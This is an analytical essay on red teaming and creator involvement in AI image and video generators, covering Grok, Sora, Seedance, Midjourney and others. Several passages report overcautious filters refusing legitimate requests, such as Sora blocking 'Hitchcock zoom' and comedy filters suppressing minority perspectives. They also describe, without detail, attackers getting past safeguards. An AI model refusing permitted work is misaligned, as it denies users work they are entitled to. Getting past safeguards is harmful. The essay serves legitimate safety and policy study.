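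OpenAI's results and the researchers' could both be right. OpenAI warns that its findings apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the versions it tested. RISE's confirmed successes against OpenAI and Google models suggest that an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

The cause is harder to identify. The gen-ai.news summary doesn't name the exact models, so they may not have included Images 2.5. If they did, OpenAI may have missed the weakness, judged it rare enough to accept, or fixed a similar attack too narrowly. OpenAI counts attempts to bypass its safeguards in an "other" category, together with religious satire and compromising pictures of real people. With the main model, 1.64% of prompts in that category led to an unsafe image, but the card has no separate figure for bypass attempts.

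### Teenagers on Sora 2

Sora 2's launch led to disputes over copyright and likeness, but the corporate accountability group Ekō looked at how well the app protected teenagers. For Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025), researchers created teen accounts and made 22 harmful videos using only basic prompts, including videos of a girl snorting a prescription painkiller, school-shooting scenes and videos that suggested self-harm.

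The announcement includes no reply from OpenAI and doesn't give the number of attempts the researchers made, so the 22 videos show that a teenager could make such material, but not how easily. The group also reports that some videos portrayed Black boys as armed or aggressive when the prompt didn't mention race. These examples are worrying, but there are too few to establish how often Sora 2 did this.

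OpenAI had tested some of this before release, and Sora 2's safeguards missed very little of the unsafe self-harm content. The company published no separate score for teen accounts or for drug use, but it may have tested both.

Ekō says the videos broke OpenAI's rules, but Ekō and OpenAI may have judged violent scenes by different standards. Checking this would require the videos and the exact rules for teenagers at the time.

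Within minutes of sign-up, the recommendation feed also showed the teen accounts antisemitic, racist and violent videos that other people had made. A red team that tests only the generator would miss this failure, which lies in what the app recommends. Testers also can't fully check a feed before launch, because it depends on what thousands of users later upload and watch.

### Records that would show the cause

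A developer could settle many of these questions by publishing a few dated records. The table shows which records would help and which case comes closest to each cause.

| Cause | Useful record | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested for it | The test plan, with the features, languages and types of account it covered | Sora 2's recommendations to teenagers, though OpenAI may have run unpublished tests |
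| Somebody found it and accepted the risk | The finding, its severity rating and who approved the release | Grok's sexual content, some of which xAI intended |
| The repair did not generalise | Success rates for old and new attacks, before and after the repair | ChatGPT's graphic images |
| The product changed | The version that testers used and a list of later changes | Grok's editing feature |

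These records could also show that several causes applied at once. For example, if testers had reported that an earlier version of Grok could undress people in images, and managers had accepted that risk because few users could reach the feature, then making it available across X would have made the risk much larger. There is no evidence that this happened, but nothing public rules it out.

### The charge of security theatre

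Security theatre is a measure that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues applied the term to the use of red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns. They did not claim that the testing itself was worthless.

Feffer and colleagues used public reports and news stories to study six red-teaming exercises. Five tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was a public event at the DEF CON hacker convention. All six revealed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release a model.

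The reports also often left out how developers had dealt with the risks they found, so readers couldn't judge whether the fixes were adequate. Only three of the six included examples of harmful outputs, and none gave the full cost of the exercise. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become a form of "approval-stamping", in which a company cites its testing as reassurance without explaining what it found or fixed.

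They found a similar pattern in published research, where most of the weaknesses that outside researchers reported to developers persisted. A rare exception was a method that made ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. The researchers told OpenAI about it 90 days before publishing their paper, but the company reduced the problem and changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks only after publication.

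The lack of cancelled releases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a developer can fix a serious fault without cancelling the product. A company that abandoned a model because of red teaming might also never publish a report about it, so a search of public reports would miss the best evidence against the charge. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see everything companies did in private. None of the six exercises focused on an image, video or audio generator, although the same questions apply to those tools.

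Defenders of red teaming can reply that its purpose is to find faults, not to certify that a product is safe. OpenAI's 2024 response to NIST had a section on the limitations of red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming a small part of a larger set of tools, and say no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem. Feffer and colleagues partly agree, since in all six cases red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

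This is a good defence of the method, but not of a company that cites red teaming mainly to reassure the public. Majumdar and colleagues themselves say that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the important ones and checks the repairs. By that standard, OpenAI's work on the first Sora was more than performative, because the company strengthened its upload checks after red teamers found gaps in them. Without a record of the tests, nobody outside xAI can judge whether the same is true of its work on Grok's editing feature.

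### Finding failures after release

**Continuous testing** accounts for changes in both products and attacks. Mindgard's follow-up test of ChatGPT showed the value of testing again after a repair. OpenAI also tests and monitors its image tools after release. It says it has expanded this monitoring, added several evaluations for higher-risk content involving minors and changed its tests to reflect harms that occur in real use. The company doesn't report how many failures this has caught, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

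Outsiders could measure Grok's output because Grok posted the images publicly. They can't do this with ChatGPT because most of its images go only to the person who requested them. A developer could have reviewers check a random sample and publish the share that broke its rules, after protecting users' privacy. But by the rule of three, even a sample of 20,000 images with no violations would be compatible with 450,000 violations a week on OpenAI's image tools. Random sampling therefore works best for common failures like Grok's, and finding rare ones still requires targeted attacks.

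**Reporting channels** let outsiders warn a developer before going public. In the Grok case, Mindgard wrote to xAI's safety address, received an automated reply and published its report 32 days later. The researchers said the technique still worked shortly before publication. OpenAI also sent Mindgard only an automated reply to its May report, and took further action after the BBC contacted it.

These examples suggest that publicity sometimes works better than a reporting channel. But they come from one security company, and problems that developers fix quickly are less likely to make the news. A good channel would at least give the finder an answer from a person, a deadline and a chance to test the repair. Testers should also report serious problems promptly. Mindgard waited 27 days to tell OpenAI about the failure it found in January.

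**Bounties** pay outsiders for the faults they find. Snap has paid hackers who attacked its image features, which shows that companies can use bounties for media generators. Deciding what to reward is difficult. Feffer and colleagues describe an exercise in which people with limited time kept attacking the same area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. A bounty that paid the same for every prohibited image could also lead people to concentrate on the easiest area.

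A developer could pay larger bounties for finding a new type of failure, or for showing that a fix doesn't generalise. Adversarial Nibbler similarly gave participants a bonus for variety. There is little public evidence on whether bounties make image and video generators safer or just produce longer lists of faults.

Legal protection would let independent researchers test a tool in good faith without risking a lawsuit or losing their accounts. Companies can make this work difficult. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch into sexual images made without consent. OpenAI prohibits attempts to bypass its safeguards, so even a researcher who does so to warn the company may be breaking its rules.

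Testers also risk committing a crime. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that further testing of Grok would probably produce material that would "trigger police at your door". Britain's planned legal defence for authorised testers could eventually reduce that risk. The EU's code of practice protects some outside evaluators from retaliation, but many media generators may fall outside the code.

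Neither measure would help an actor much if they want to test whether a video generator will make sexual images from their own photograph. The actor consents to the test, but could still lose an account they need for work.

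## How artists are brought in before release, and what they have changed

When a developer invites an artist to try a generator before release, the artist can look for its faults without risking their account. How much influence the artist gains depends on what the developer wants from them.

| Kind of involvement | What the creator does | What power it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on usefulness | Uses the tool for real work and reports what helps or gets in the way | None, because the developer can ignore the advice |
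| Adversarial testing | Tries to make the tool break a rule, copy a work or misuse a likeness | None over the decision, although a failure that staff can reproduce is hard to dismiss |
| Joint design | Helps choose features, limits or training data while they can still change | A share in some decisions, usually with the developer having the last word |
| A say over release | Approves the release, sets conditions or refuses | The creator can delay or stop the tool |

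One person can do more than one of these at once. An animator who complains that a tool keeps adding nudity to innocent scenes is both commenting on its usefulness and reporting a safety fault.

Researchers who study participation use a similar scale, which runs from consulting people, to including them, to collaborating with them, to letting them own the project. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) defines collaborators as people who help create something but have less authority than the researchers, and owners as people who have authority over the outcome. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed AI projects that described themselves as participatory and interviewed people who worked on such projects. Most projects only consulted participants, who commented on particular parts of a system but made few decisions about the whole. Some teams used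 stand-ins to represent the people affected, which Delgado and colleagues warn can strengthen existing power inequalities.

The artists' programmes below also consisted mostly of consultation. None of the companies has described giving artists a vote on release.

### OpenAI's early access programme for Sora

OpenAI began working with artists soon after it announced Sora in February 2024. In *Sora* (2024), posted on 25 March, OpenAI said it wanted to learn how the tool might help artists' creative process. By the release on 9 December, more than 300 users in more than 60 countries had made over 500,000 requests in nine months, according to OpenAI. That is an average of about 1,700 requests each, or six a day, although some artists joined late.

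The separate red team tested a little over 15,000 outputs. The artists used Sora more than 30 times as much, so they were more likely to run into rare faults that appear in ordinary work. But the number of requests doesn't measure how much feedback they gave, and OpenAI's system card doesn't show how many comments they made or how many of the artists were film-makers, illustrators or animators.

The Toronto production company shy kids was one of the first groups to get access to Sora, which it used for *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, said in an interview for fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024) that Sora had no feature for keeping a character the same from shot to shot, so the balloon sometimes changed colour or had a face on it. His rough guess was that the team generated 300 times as much footage as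 it used.

Camera directions were another problem. Cederberg said OpenAI's researchers "hadn't really been thinking like filmmakers" before they approached artists, and they seemed surprised that anyone wanted to specify camera movements. In the first version, the camera angles were close to random. By mid-April, Cederberg thought a request for a pan would work about six times in ten. A red team looking for prohibited content would have had little reason to report this fault.

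The film-makers also found that Sora refused too many requests. Cederberg once described a shot by naming the director known for it, and Sora refused. It also refused "Hitchcock zoom", an ordinary name for a camera technique. By December, OpenAI was rewriting requests that named a living artist. This rewriting would probably have let Cederberg's shot go ahead without the director's name, but OpenAI doesn't say whether film-makers' complaints influenced the rule.

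### What the artists changed

The clearest change was to the visible watermark. Artists explained how it limited their work, and OpenAI says this informed its decision to let paying users download videos without it. A director can hardly use a clip in a finished film if a company's logo moves across it. The downloaded files still contained the embedded C2PA record.

This change helped creative work but reduced safety somewhat. Anyone can see a watermark, but viewers have to know how to check an embedded record, and the record is easily lost. Payment is a poor test of who is an artist. At launch Sora was available only with ChatGPT's paid Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), and a person making fake news clips could subscribe too. Clean downloads for studios that had verified their identity might have met the same need with less risk. By March 2026 OpenAI had a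 rule based on content, under which videos made from uploaded pictures of people always had a watermark when users shared them.

OpenAI also says the programme taught it that artists would need more flexibility on some sensitive themes than it allowed in a general tool such as ChatGPT. It doesn't name the themes or say how far it moved the limits, so readers can't tell whether a battle scene that Sora blocked in June would have passed in December. The programme also helped OpenAI identify areas that needed tighter restrictions, but the company doesn't name those either.

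Correcting a filter that blocks bloodless battle scenes makes a tool more flexible without necessarily making it less safe. But if the developer changes the rule so that film-makers can show more blood, the tool will produce more violent material. Whether that is a problem depends largely on who else gets the same setting.

The artists' requests contributed most directly to safety when OpenAI used them in its evaluations. They represented what people ask for when they are making something, whereas red teamers' prompts represent what an attacker might try. The artists' requests would therefore be well suited to measuring how often filters block legitimate work. OpenAI's system card includes no false refusal rate for them, though the company may have measured one without publishing it.

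OpenAI did not give the artists everything they wanted. The artists valued being able to upload images of real people, but at launch OpenAI limited this to what *Sora is here* calls "a small group of early testers". OpenAI announced wider access in March 2026, about fifteen months after launch.

The restriction made the tool less convenient for artists in order to protect people who might appear in a deepfake. That was reasonable, since a film-maker can usually find another way to make a shot.

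None of the specific changes that OpenAI credits to artists concerns the copying of their own work.

### The protest of 26 November 2024

Some of the artists came to believe that the programme mainly served OpenAI's publicity. Jake Elwes, a media artist who had worked with AI for nearly a decade, was invited in October 2024. Elwes's personal statement, *Jake Elwes*, describes a fast-moving programme on the messaging service Slack, with an optional film competition whose winners would help to showcase Sora. Elwes told OpenAI early on that any contribution would have to engage critically with the tool, and considered using the company's terms of use as prompts.

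Elwes and other testers opened Sora to the public on 26 November instead of submitting a film. They used their early access to connect OpenAI's servers to a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so that anyone could type in a request. According to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024), users made 217 videos before OpenAI cut off access after three hours. The model itself never left OpenAI's servers. A leak of its code and weights would have been much more serious, as Goldman (2024) points out in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*.

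In an open letter, the protesters complained that hundreds of artists were testing Sora, finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. They considered the competition, through which a few artists would have their films screened, minimal compensation compared with the publicity OpenAI would receive. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every output before artists could share it. They called the programme "art washing", meaning that it used artists to make Sora seem good for the arts. They did not object to AI as an artistic tool, and they recommended several open-source video generators.

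OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to use the tool or give feedback. A spokesperson told Goldman that hundreds of artists had helped the company prioritise features and safeguards, and that it would continue to support them with free access, grants and events. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that artists only had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details.

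The reply fairly answers any suggestion that OpenAI forced artists to work, and free use of an unreleased generator had some value to a film-maker. But the reply doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have paid for work that it says influenced the product. The statements that Goldman and The Decoder quote also don't address the approval of clips.

OpenAI had a reason to require approval, because a convincing deepfake from an unreleased tool could spread quickly. But the rule also stopped artists from publishing an embarrassing failure without the company's permission. That is a serious restriction on someone who thinks they are there to test the tool, though a director preparing a showcase film may accept it.

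The protesters wrote that OpenAI had promised them a role as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", but the system card treats artists and red teamers as separate groups. Being classed as a red teamer can affect pay. OpenAI promises to pay all members of its Red Teaming Network for the projects they join, and requires them to sign nondisclosure agreements (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The company's invitation to join the network lists 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, law and finance, but not art, film or music. The list isn't exhaustive, but an illustrator could easily conclude from it that OpenAI wasn't looking for artists.

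The protesters also said they were not OpenAI's "training data". The system card's description of the human feedback used for training mentions AI trainers, red teamers and employees, but not the artists.

It is hard to tell how many participants agreed with the protest. The programme had about 300 participants, and seventeen named artists and groups signed the original letter, along with some anonymous testers. More than 600 artists eventually signed, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists*, but the protesters had invited the public to add their names, so this figure doesn't measure opinion within the programme. Tech.co quotes a man bound by the confidentiality agreement as saying that most artists were "excited about being involved". Elwes acknowledges that there was a backlash from other artists and that not everyone can risk falling out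 with a large technology company.

OpenAI released Sora 13 days after the protest. In the system card, OpenAI names the individual red teamers but thanks the artists only as a group. The card doesn't mention the protest or attribute any change to it.

### Programmes at Meta, Google and YouTube

Other companies have shown unfinished tools to creators. Meta's *Partnering with Blumhouse, creators, and the entertainment industry* (October 2024) described a trial of Movie Gen, a set of models for generating and editing video and sound. Google DeepMind (2025) developed Music AI Sandbox, a collection of experimental tools for musicians. YouTube's *Partnering with Creative Artists Agency* announced a pilot of a tool that finds AI-generated videos of a person's face.

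| Programme | Who took part | Stage | Published terms | Documented change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Movie Gen | Film-makers chosen by the production company Blumhouse, and some online creators | Before Meta put the models in any public product | Participants gave feedback and used the clips in films, some of which Meta showed on its website | None named |
| Google's Music AI Sandbox | Musicians, producers and songwriters | From 2023, with wider US access in April 2025 | Musicians could sign up and give feedback | Musicians "guided" development, with no specific example |
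| YouTube's likeness detection | Clients of the talent agency CAA, then leading YouTube creators | Early-stage technology, from December 2024 | Identity checks, with the right to leave and have the setup data deleted | General refinements, with no specific example |

The Movie Gen group included the directors Aneesh Chaganty and Casey Affleck, and the Spurlock Sisters. They worked with Meta's researchers early enough to affect the product, which the company didn't plan to release until at least the following year. Meta says it received "actionable, concrete feedback" to implement before release, but the comments it reports are nearly all praise. For example, the directors liked using the tool to explore mood and visual ideas, and found some of its unexpected responses inspiring.

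Blumhouse is best known for horror films, so its directors would have been well placed to test whether Movie Gen blocked too many frightening but legitimate scenes. Meta doesn't say whether they did, whether it paid them, or who could approve the finished films.

Google describes something closer to joint design. It says it created Music AI Sandbox in close collaboration with musicians, starting two years before it gave wider access to musicians in the United States. The tools can continue music that a user uploads or create new samples, according to eWeek's *Music AI Sandbox's Enhancements*. On a page about the tools, Google DeepMind says it is also working with artists to develop guardrails that address their concerns, but it doesn't name the concerns or the guardrails. A singer worried about voice cloning can't tell from the page whether anyone raised that problem or what Google did about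 it.

Unlike the film-makers and musicians, the participants in YouTube's pilot took part because others might imitate them. CAA's clients included actors and athletes, some of whom had already seen AI copies of themselves. They tested whether the tool could find AI videos of them and gave feedback on its controls. YouTube also tested the tool with top creators, including MrBeast.

The company then expanded the programme in stages. In October 2025 it gave access to more than 5,000 creators, choosing those it thought had the most immediate use for the tool, according to a YouTube manager quoted in TheWrap's *YouTube Launches First Wave of AI Likeness Detection Tools for Creators*. Politicians and journalists got access in March 2026, and celebrities and their agencies in April. YouTube later began extending access to all creators aged 18 and over, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face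 shield now covers every creator 18 and over*.

To join YouTube's likeness detection program, people must submit a government ID and a video selfie. That is a lot to ask of someone worried about misuse of their face, but YouTube says it uses the setup data only to verify identity and not to train Google's generative models, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection Access to Celebs, Talent Agencies*.

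YouTube says in *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) that CAA and three other agencies and management companies helped it refine its likeness detection tool, but it doesn't describe the refinements. One was probably that celebrities no longer need a YouTube channel to use the tool, though YouTube doesn't say that the agencies asked for this.

The tool gives performers information and lets them request a video's removal, but YouTube makes the decision and may leave the video up as parody or satire, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). YouTube has called the number of removals so far "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* (2026). This could mean that most of the videos are harmless, that people don't bother to complain, or that the tool misses the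 worst ones. The total number of matches and requests would help distinguish these explanations.

Agencies and production companies are also the kind of stand-ins that Delgado and colleagues warn about. CAA knows what a famous actor needs, and Blumhouse can quickly find directors who will use a tool well, but neither is an obvious representative of a background actor or an illustrator who sells work online.

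### A film artist's uninvited tests

Reid Southen, a concept artist who had worked on *The Matrix Resurrections* and *The Hunger Games*, tested the image generator Midjourney without being invited to. In late 2023 he noticed that an early version of Midjourney v6, which subscribers could already use, produced pictures almost identical to shots from well-known films. He then teamed up with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, published in January 2024, presents the results of two weeks of tests. Southen came up with the idea for the investigation and produced all the images, and Marcus wrote the first draft.

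They first asked Midjourney for scenes from named films and got close copies. To see whether users could copy a film by accident, Southen then described characters without naming them or their films, and Midjourney still drew recognisable characters from films and video games. In a third set of tests, even very general requests produced images that closely resembled particular film frames. In all, they found hundreds of examples. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 also drew trademarked characters that the prompts hadn't named.

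This matters to professional users as well as film studios. A designer could sell a picture without knowing that it copied someone else's work, because neither tool gave a warning or listed its sources.

The tests show that such copying could happen, but not how often it did. Marcus and Southen acknowledge this and leave it to lawyers to decide which images would infringe copyright. Their main finding was easy to repeat. In *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, Tom's Hardware tried some of the same prompts and found similar problems with most of the major image generators.

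Southen's experience probably helped more with recognising the copies than with producing them. Marcus wrote that the first results took Southen almost no effort. Most people can recognise Darth Vader, but only someone who knows films well is likely to match a picture to a particular frame. Even Southen would be unlikely to recognise a copy of a little-known photographer's work. The tests are therefore much better evidence about famous characters, which the models had probably seen many times in training, than about the artists least able to afford a lawyer.

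Midjourney responded by banning Southen on the day he reported his first results. He opened new accounts to continue the work, and the company banned those too without refunding his subscriptions. It also added a rule that anyone who uses the service to try to violate other people's intellectual property rights could face legal action or a permanent ban. The company may have wanted to deter people who copy films for profit, but the rule could also cover someone who tests for copying to report it. Marcus and Southen argue that the rule discourages red teaming.

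OpenAI may have responded by changing its filters. One user found that a prompt that had produced a *Star Wars* robot was later refused. Marcus and Southen doubted that blocking requests one at a time would solve the problem, partly because it can also block harmless ones. A few months later, for example, Sora refused "Hitchcock zoom".

Southen had no early access and lost his accounts, but he had no confidentiality agreement and didn't need anyone's approval to publish. He and Marcus could therefore ask whether the developer should have used the artists' work at all, a question companies rarely mention when describing their own programmes. They wanted companies to train image generators only on properly licensed material. Rights holders can press that demand in court after a launch, but artists who first see a tool as testers usually do so after the developer has trained the model.

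## Whether involving affected creators early improves safety

Involving creators early makes a generator safer only if they change its design and the new design does less harm than the old one would have, and each condition needs its own evidence.

Suppose a voice actor tries an unreleased video generator and notices that a villain it generated sounds like a colleague. The developer then adds a check for voices that resemble known performers. The actor's dated comment, the versions of the tool before and after it, and a note explaining why staff made the change would show that the actor influenced the design. It would also help to know whether developers of similar tools added the same check without hearing from an actor.

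The check might still miss most imitations, or block every deep voice. The developer could send the same requests to both versions, have people judge the clips without knowing which version made them, and count the imitations that got through and the harmless clips that the check blocked. Complaints after release would show whether the change helped in practice, although they can also fall because fewer people use the tool.

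The timing of the actor's comment matters only if it would have achieved less after launch. Disputes over two video generators, OpenAI's Sora 2 and ByteDance's Seedance, offer some evidence on this, because the main objections to both came after the public could use them.

### Sora 2 and its two rules

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, people had to opt in before anyone could use their likeness, but copyrighted characters were available unless their owners opted out. The Wall Street Journal had reported the day before that OpenAI had been telling studios and talent agencies about the opt-out rule over the previous week. A week's notice gave them little chance to influence the decision.

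Videos of famous characters soon filled the app. On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the company would give rights holders more detailed control over characters, similar to the opt-in rule for people. Atlas Cloud's *Five Studios, Two Senators, One Target* (2026), a history of these disputes by a company that sells access to Seedance, presents the change as a concession to Hollywood. But the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, dates its public statement on the release to 6 October on its *Defending Creators* page, three days after Altman's post. The studios may have complained privately before then.

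Altman also wrote that OpenAI had discussed the problem at length before launch but could do more than theorise once people were using the product. Nobody can predict everything users will make, but OpenAI didn't need a launch to learn that people would ask for cartoon characters. Southen and Marcus had published their pictures of copied characters, including some from OpenAI's own image generator, almost two years earlier.

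The actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness appeared in Sora 2 videos although he had never opted in, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union. On 20 October, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent agency groups issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who hadn't opted in.

In Cranston's case, the rule was already roughly what performers wanted, but the safeguards didn't enforce it. If OpenAI had only asked him about the policy in August, he might well have approved it. Someone, not necessarily an actor, needed to test the safeguards by trying to make videos of well-known actors. With the opt-out rule for characters, the studios objected to the rule itself, so they would still have objected if testers had confirmed that the product followed it perfectly.

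OpenAI changed its policy and said it had changed its safeguards, but it published no failure rates for copied characters or for ordinary imitations of real people, before or after the changes. The Sora 2 scores covered sexual content using a person's likeness, so they would not have counted a non-sexual imitation of Bryan Cranston. The published figures therefore do not show how much the changes reduced copying.

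A commercial deal then complicated any later comparison. Disney licensed more than 200 characters to OpenAI in December 2025, according to Information Age's *China's Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood*. Under such a licence, the same video of Mickey Mouse can change from a violation to a permitted use. The companies announced that the deal didn't cover actors' likenesses or voices, so it didn't help someone in Cranston's position.

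OpenAI took Sora offline in April 2026, reportedly to free computing power and staff, so the closure isn't good evidence that the disputes made the product fail. Outsiders can no longer test whether the later safeguards worked.

### Seedance, before and after the letters

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched Seedance 2.0 in China on 12 February 2026. A user could upload up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as references for a new video. Within a day, people had used it to make a fight scene between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt and a new ending for *Stranger Things*.

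The MPA objected on the day of the launch. Its head, Charles Rivkin, said that the service operated "without meaningful safeguards against infringement" (Mann, 2026, *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*). Disney sent a legal demand the next day, and four more studios followed within about a week. ByteDance told the BBC that it was strengthening its "current safeguards", according to Screen Daily.

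That didn't satisfy the MPA, which sent its own cease and desist letter on 20 February. It was the association's first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter* (2026). In the letter, the MPA gave examples of copied characters, said it needed "far more than general statements", and gave ByteDance until 27 February to confirm in writing what it had done.

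In mid-March ByteDance delayed the international release of Seedance 2.0 (EMARKETER, *ByteDance delays Seedance 2.0's global rollout amid Hollywood IP pushback*). The tool began to reach other countries later that month through ByteDance's editing app CapCut, and it no longer made videos from pictures or clips of real faces. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company's safety and intellectual property teams had worked with an outside red-teaming partner before this release. ByteDance doesn't appear to have published the partner's results.

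These safeguards came too late to prevent the first wave of Chinese videos, but they were in place when Americans got Seedance on 7 April. The same objections therefore came after the Chinese release but before the American one, so comparing the two groups' videos could in principle show the value of acting before release. The comparison would be rough, because the Chinese apps may have had other filters and their users may have wanted different characters.

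The April safeguards were far from complete. According to Atlas Cloud, when one outlet tested the filters in mid-April, they caught requests that named protected material but missed less direct ones.

ByteDance released the next version, Seedance 2.5, on 31 July. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a short summary of an exclusive by the trade publication Deadline, says research found the new version "successfully blocking" attempts to copy Hollywood material. The summary doesn't name the researchers, describe their method or give the number of attempts.

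Those details could change what the result means. Seedance 2.0 might have passed the same test in April if the researchers typed only the names of famous characters. The result would be much more impressive if they kept rewording their requests and uploaded reference pictures. They would also have needed to test original characters, because a filter could block Hollywood's superheroes by rejecting every caped hero, including original ones.

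On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on how they intend to work together, covering ByteDance's video and image models in TikTok, CapCut and other products. According to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), the two sides began talking shortly after the February letter, and Seedance 2.5 reflected "continued advances in IP protections". The announcement mentions no payments, licences or failure rates, and Knapp (2026) notes in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that the parties didn't readily share specific details.

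The talks had been going on for months when Seedance 2.5 came out, so the studios may have influenced that version before its release. If they did, that would be the closest example of early involvement in either dispute. To show that they did, ByteDance would need to publish what the studios asked for, when they asked, and what its engineers changed in response.

### Several causes at once

Suppose that Seedance 2.5 really does copy fewer films than Seedance 2.0 did. The studios' advice is only one possible reason.

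| What changed | When | How it could have reduced copying without the studios' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal threats | From February 2026 | Managers may have given engineers more time to improve filters they already had |
| Political pressure | March | ByteDance may have wanted to protect its American business |
| Outside red teaming | Before the international release | Testers may have found the gaps themselves |
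| The model | 31 July | New training may have changed how readily it reproduced characters |

Two US senators dismissed ByteDance's promises as "a delay tactic" in a letter to its chief executive and told the company to shut Seedance down, according to *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

The new model also makes a simple comparison difficult. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, ten video clips and ten audio clips at once, and it can produce 30 seconds of video in one go. More reference material could make copying easier, so a filter might have improved a great deal even if the failure rate stayed the same. Testers could separate the two effects by running the old filters on the new model's videos, but only ByteDance could arrange that.

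An improvement in one product may not reduce the total amount of copying. OpenAI restricted characters in Sora 2 in October 2025, and by February people were making the same sort of video with Seedance. Some of them may have switched from Sora 2.

The two cases show that creators can also change a product after launch, at least if they have Disney's legal resources or Bryan Cranston's fame. Within three days, Altman had promised new controls for characters, and within three weeks OpenAI had announced stronger protection for performers. ByteDance took about six weeks to release Seedance abroad with new safeguards, and about six months to reach its agreement with the MPA. An unknown illustrator would probably have waited longer for changes.

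Late changes also can't undo earlier harm. People had already copied and shared the first videos. Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, so a developer that reacts within weeks can still be very late. Filters added after launch also don't change the training data.

A company may still prefer to wait before involving creators. marsmag, in *Seedance 2.0 and the New AI Hollywood Playbook*, argues that letting users make protected characters, then restricting those characters once the model is well known, has become a reliable way to get publicity. This is commentary and doesn't prove what anyone at ByteDance intended, but the incentive is real. It would be weaker if companies expected to pay for copying that happened before they added filters.

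### What research on participation has found

The closest large body of research concerns business software. *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (Jun He and William King, 2008) combined the results of 82 empirical studies and found that participation had a minimal to moderate benefit. It improved people's attitudes and behaviour, such as their satisfaction with a system, more than it improved measures of productivity.

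A later review, Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi's *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (2015), also found mixed results across 87 studies published between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 52 (60%) reported that involving users contributed to success, 12 reported a negative effect and 23 were uncertain. These counts don't measure the size of the benefit, because a small survey counts as much as a large one. Bano and Zowghi also found too little evidence to support claims that it matters when users join, which is the question here.

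These findings apply only partly to media generators. A clerk who helps design an accounting system will use it, so the clerk's satisfaction is a sensible measure of success, whereas an actor whose face appears in a deepfake may never have opened the generator. The research gives some reason to expect that creators can improve a tool for their own use, but it provides almost no evidence about people whom other users might harm.

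If participation improves attitudes more than performance, artists may leave an early access programme feeling better about a generator that is no safer. A survey of the participants would then give the developer a misleadingly good result.

Research with performers is closer in subject but much smaller. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Piotr Mirowski and colleagues ran three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. The comedians wrote material with chatbots, filled in a questionnaire and discussed the results. Many found the jokes bland. They also complained that safety filters suppressed material from minority perspectives, which some regarded as censorship.

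A conventional red team might have recorded those refusals as successes. The study is therefore good evidence that performers can notice a fault in a safeguard that its developers may have missed. But it tested only text, and it didn't follow a change through to a finished product. The comedians had all chosen to use AI, so they can't represent those who reject it.

Glaze is a program from the University of Chicago that makes faint changes to an artwork so that an image model trained on it learns the wrong style. Its developers worked with professional artists and ran user studies with more than 1,000 of them. The artists helped assess, for example, how much visible change to their pictures they would tolerate. Shawn Shan and colleagues reported in *Glaze* (2023) that the program disrupted more than 92% of imitation attempts under normal conditions, and more than 85% when the imitator tried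 to get around it.

A year later, Robert Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and similar programs in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* and found that someone with ordinary image-processing tools could greatly weaken the protection. Artists had been closely involved in building Glaze to protect their own work, but a determined copier could still defeat it. The artists knew what they wanted to protect and how much distortion they could accept, but other researchers were better placed to find the technical weakness.

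Glaze's developers and the artists wanted the same outcome, whereas a company selling a generator may want to keep a feature that artists want removed. Critics of participation focus on this kind of conflict. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an essay on American urban programmes, describes eight rungs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein classed the third and fourth rungs, informing and consulting, as tokenism because the people in charge can listen and then do as they planned.

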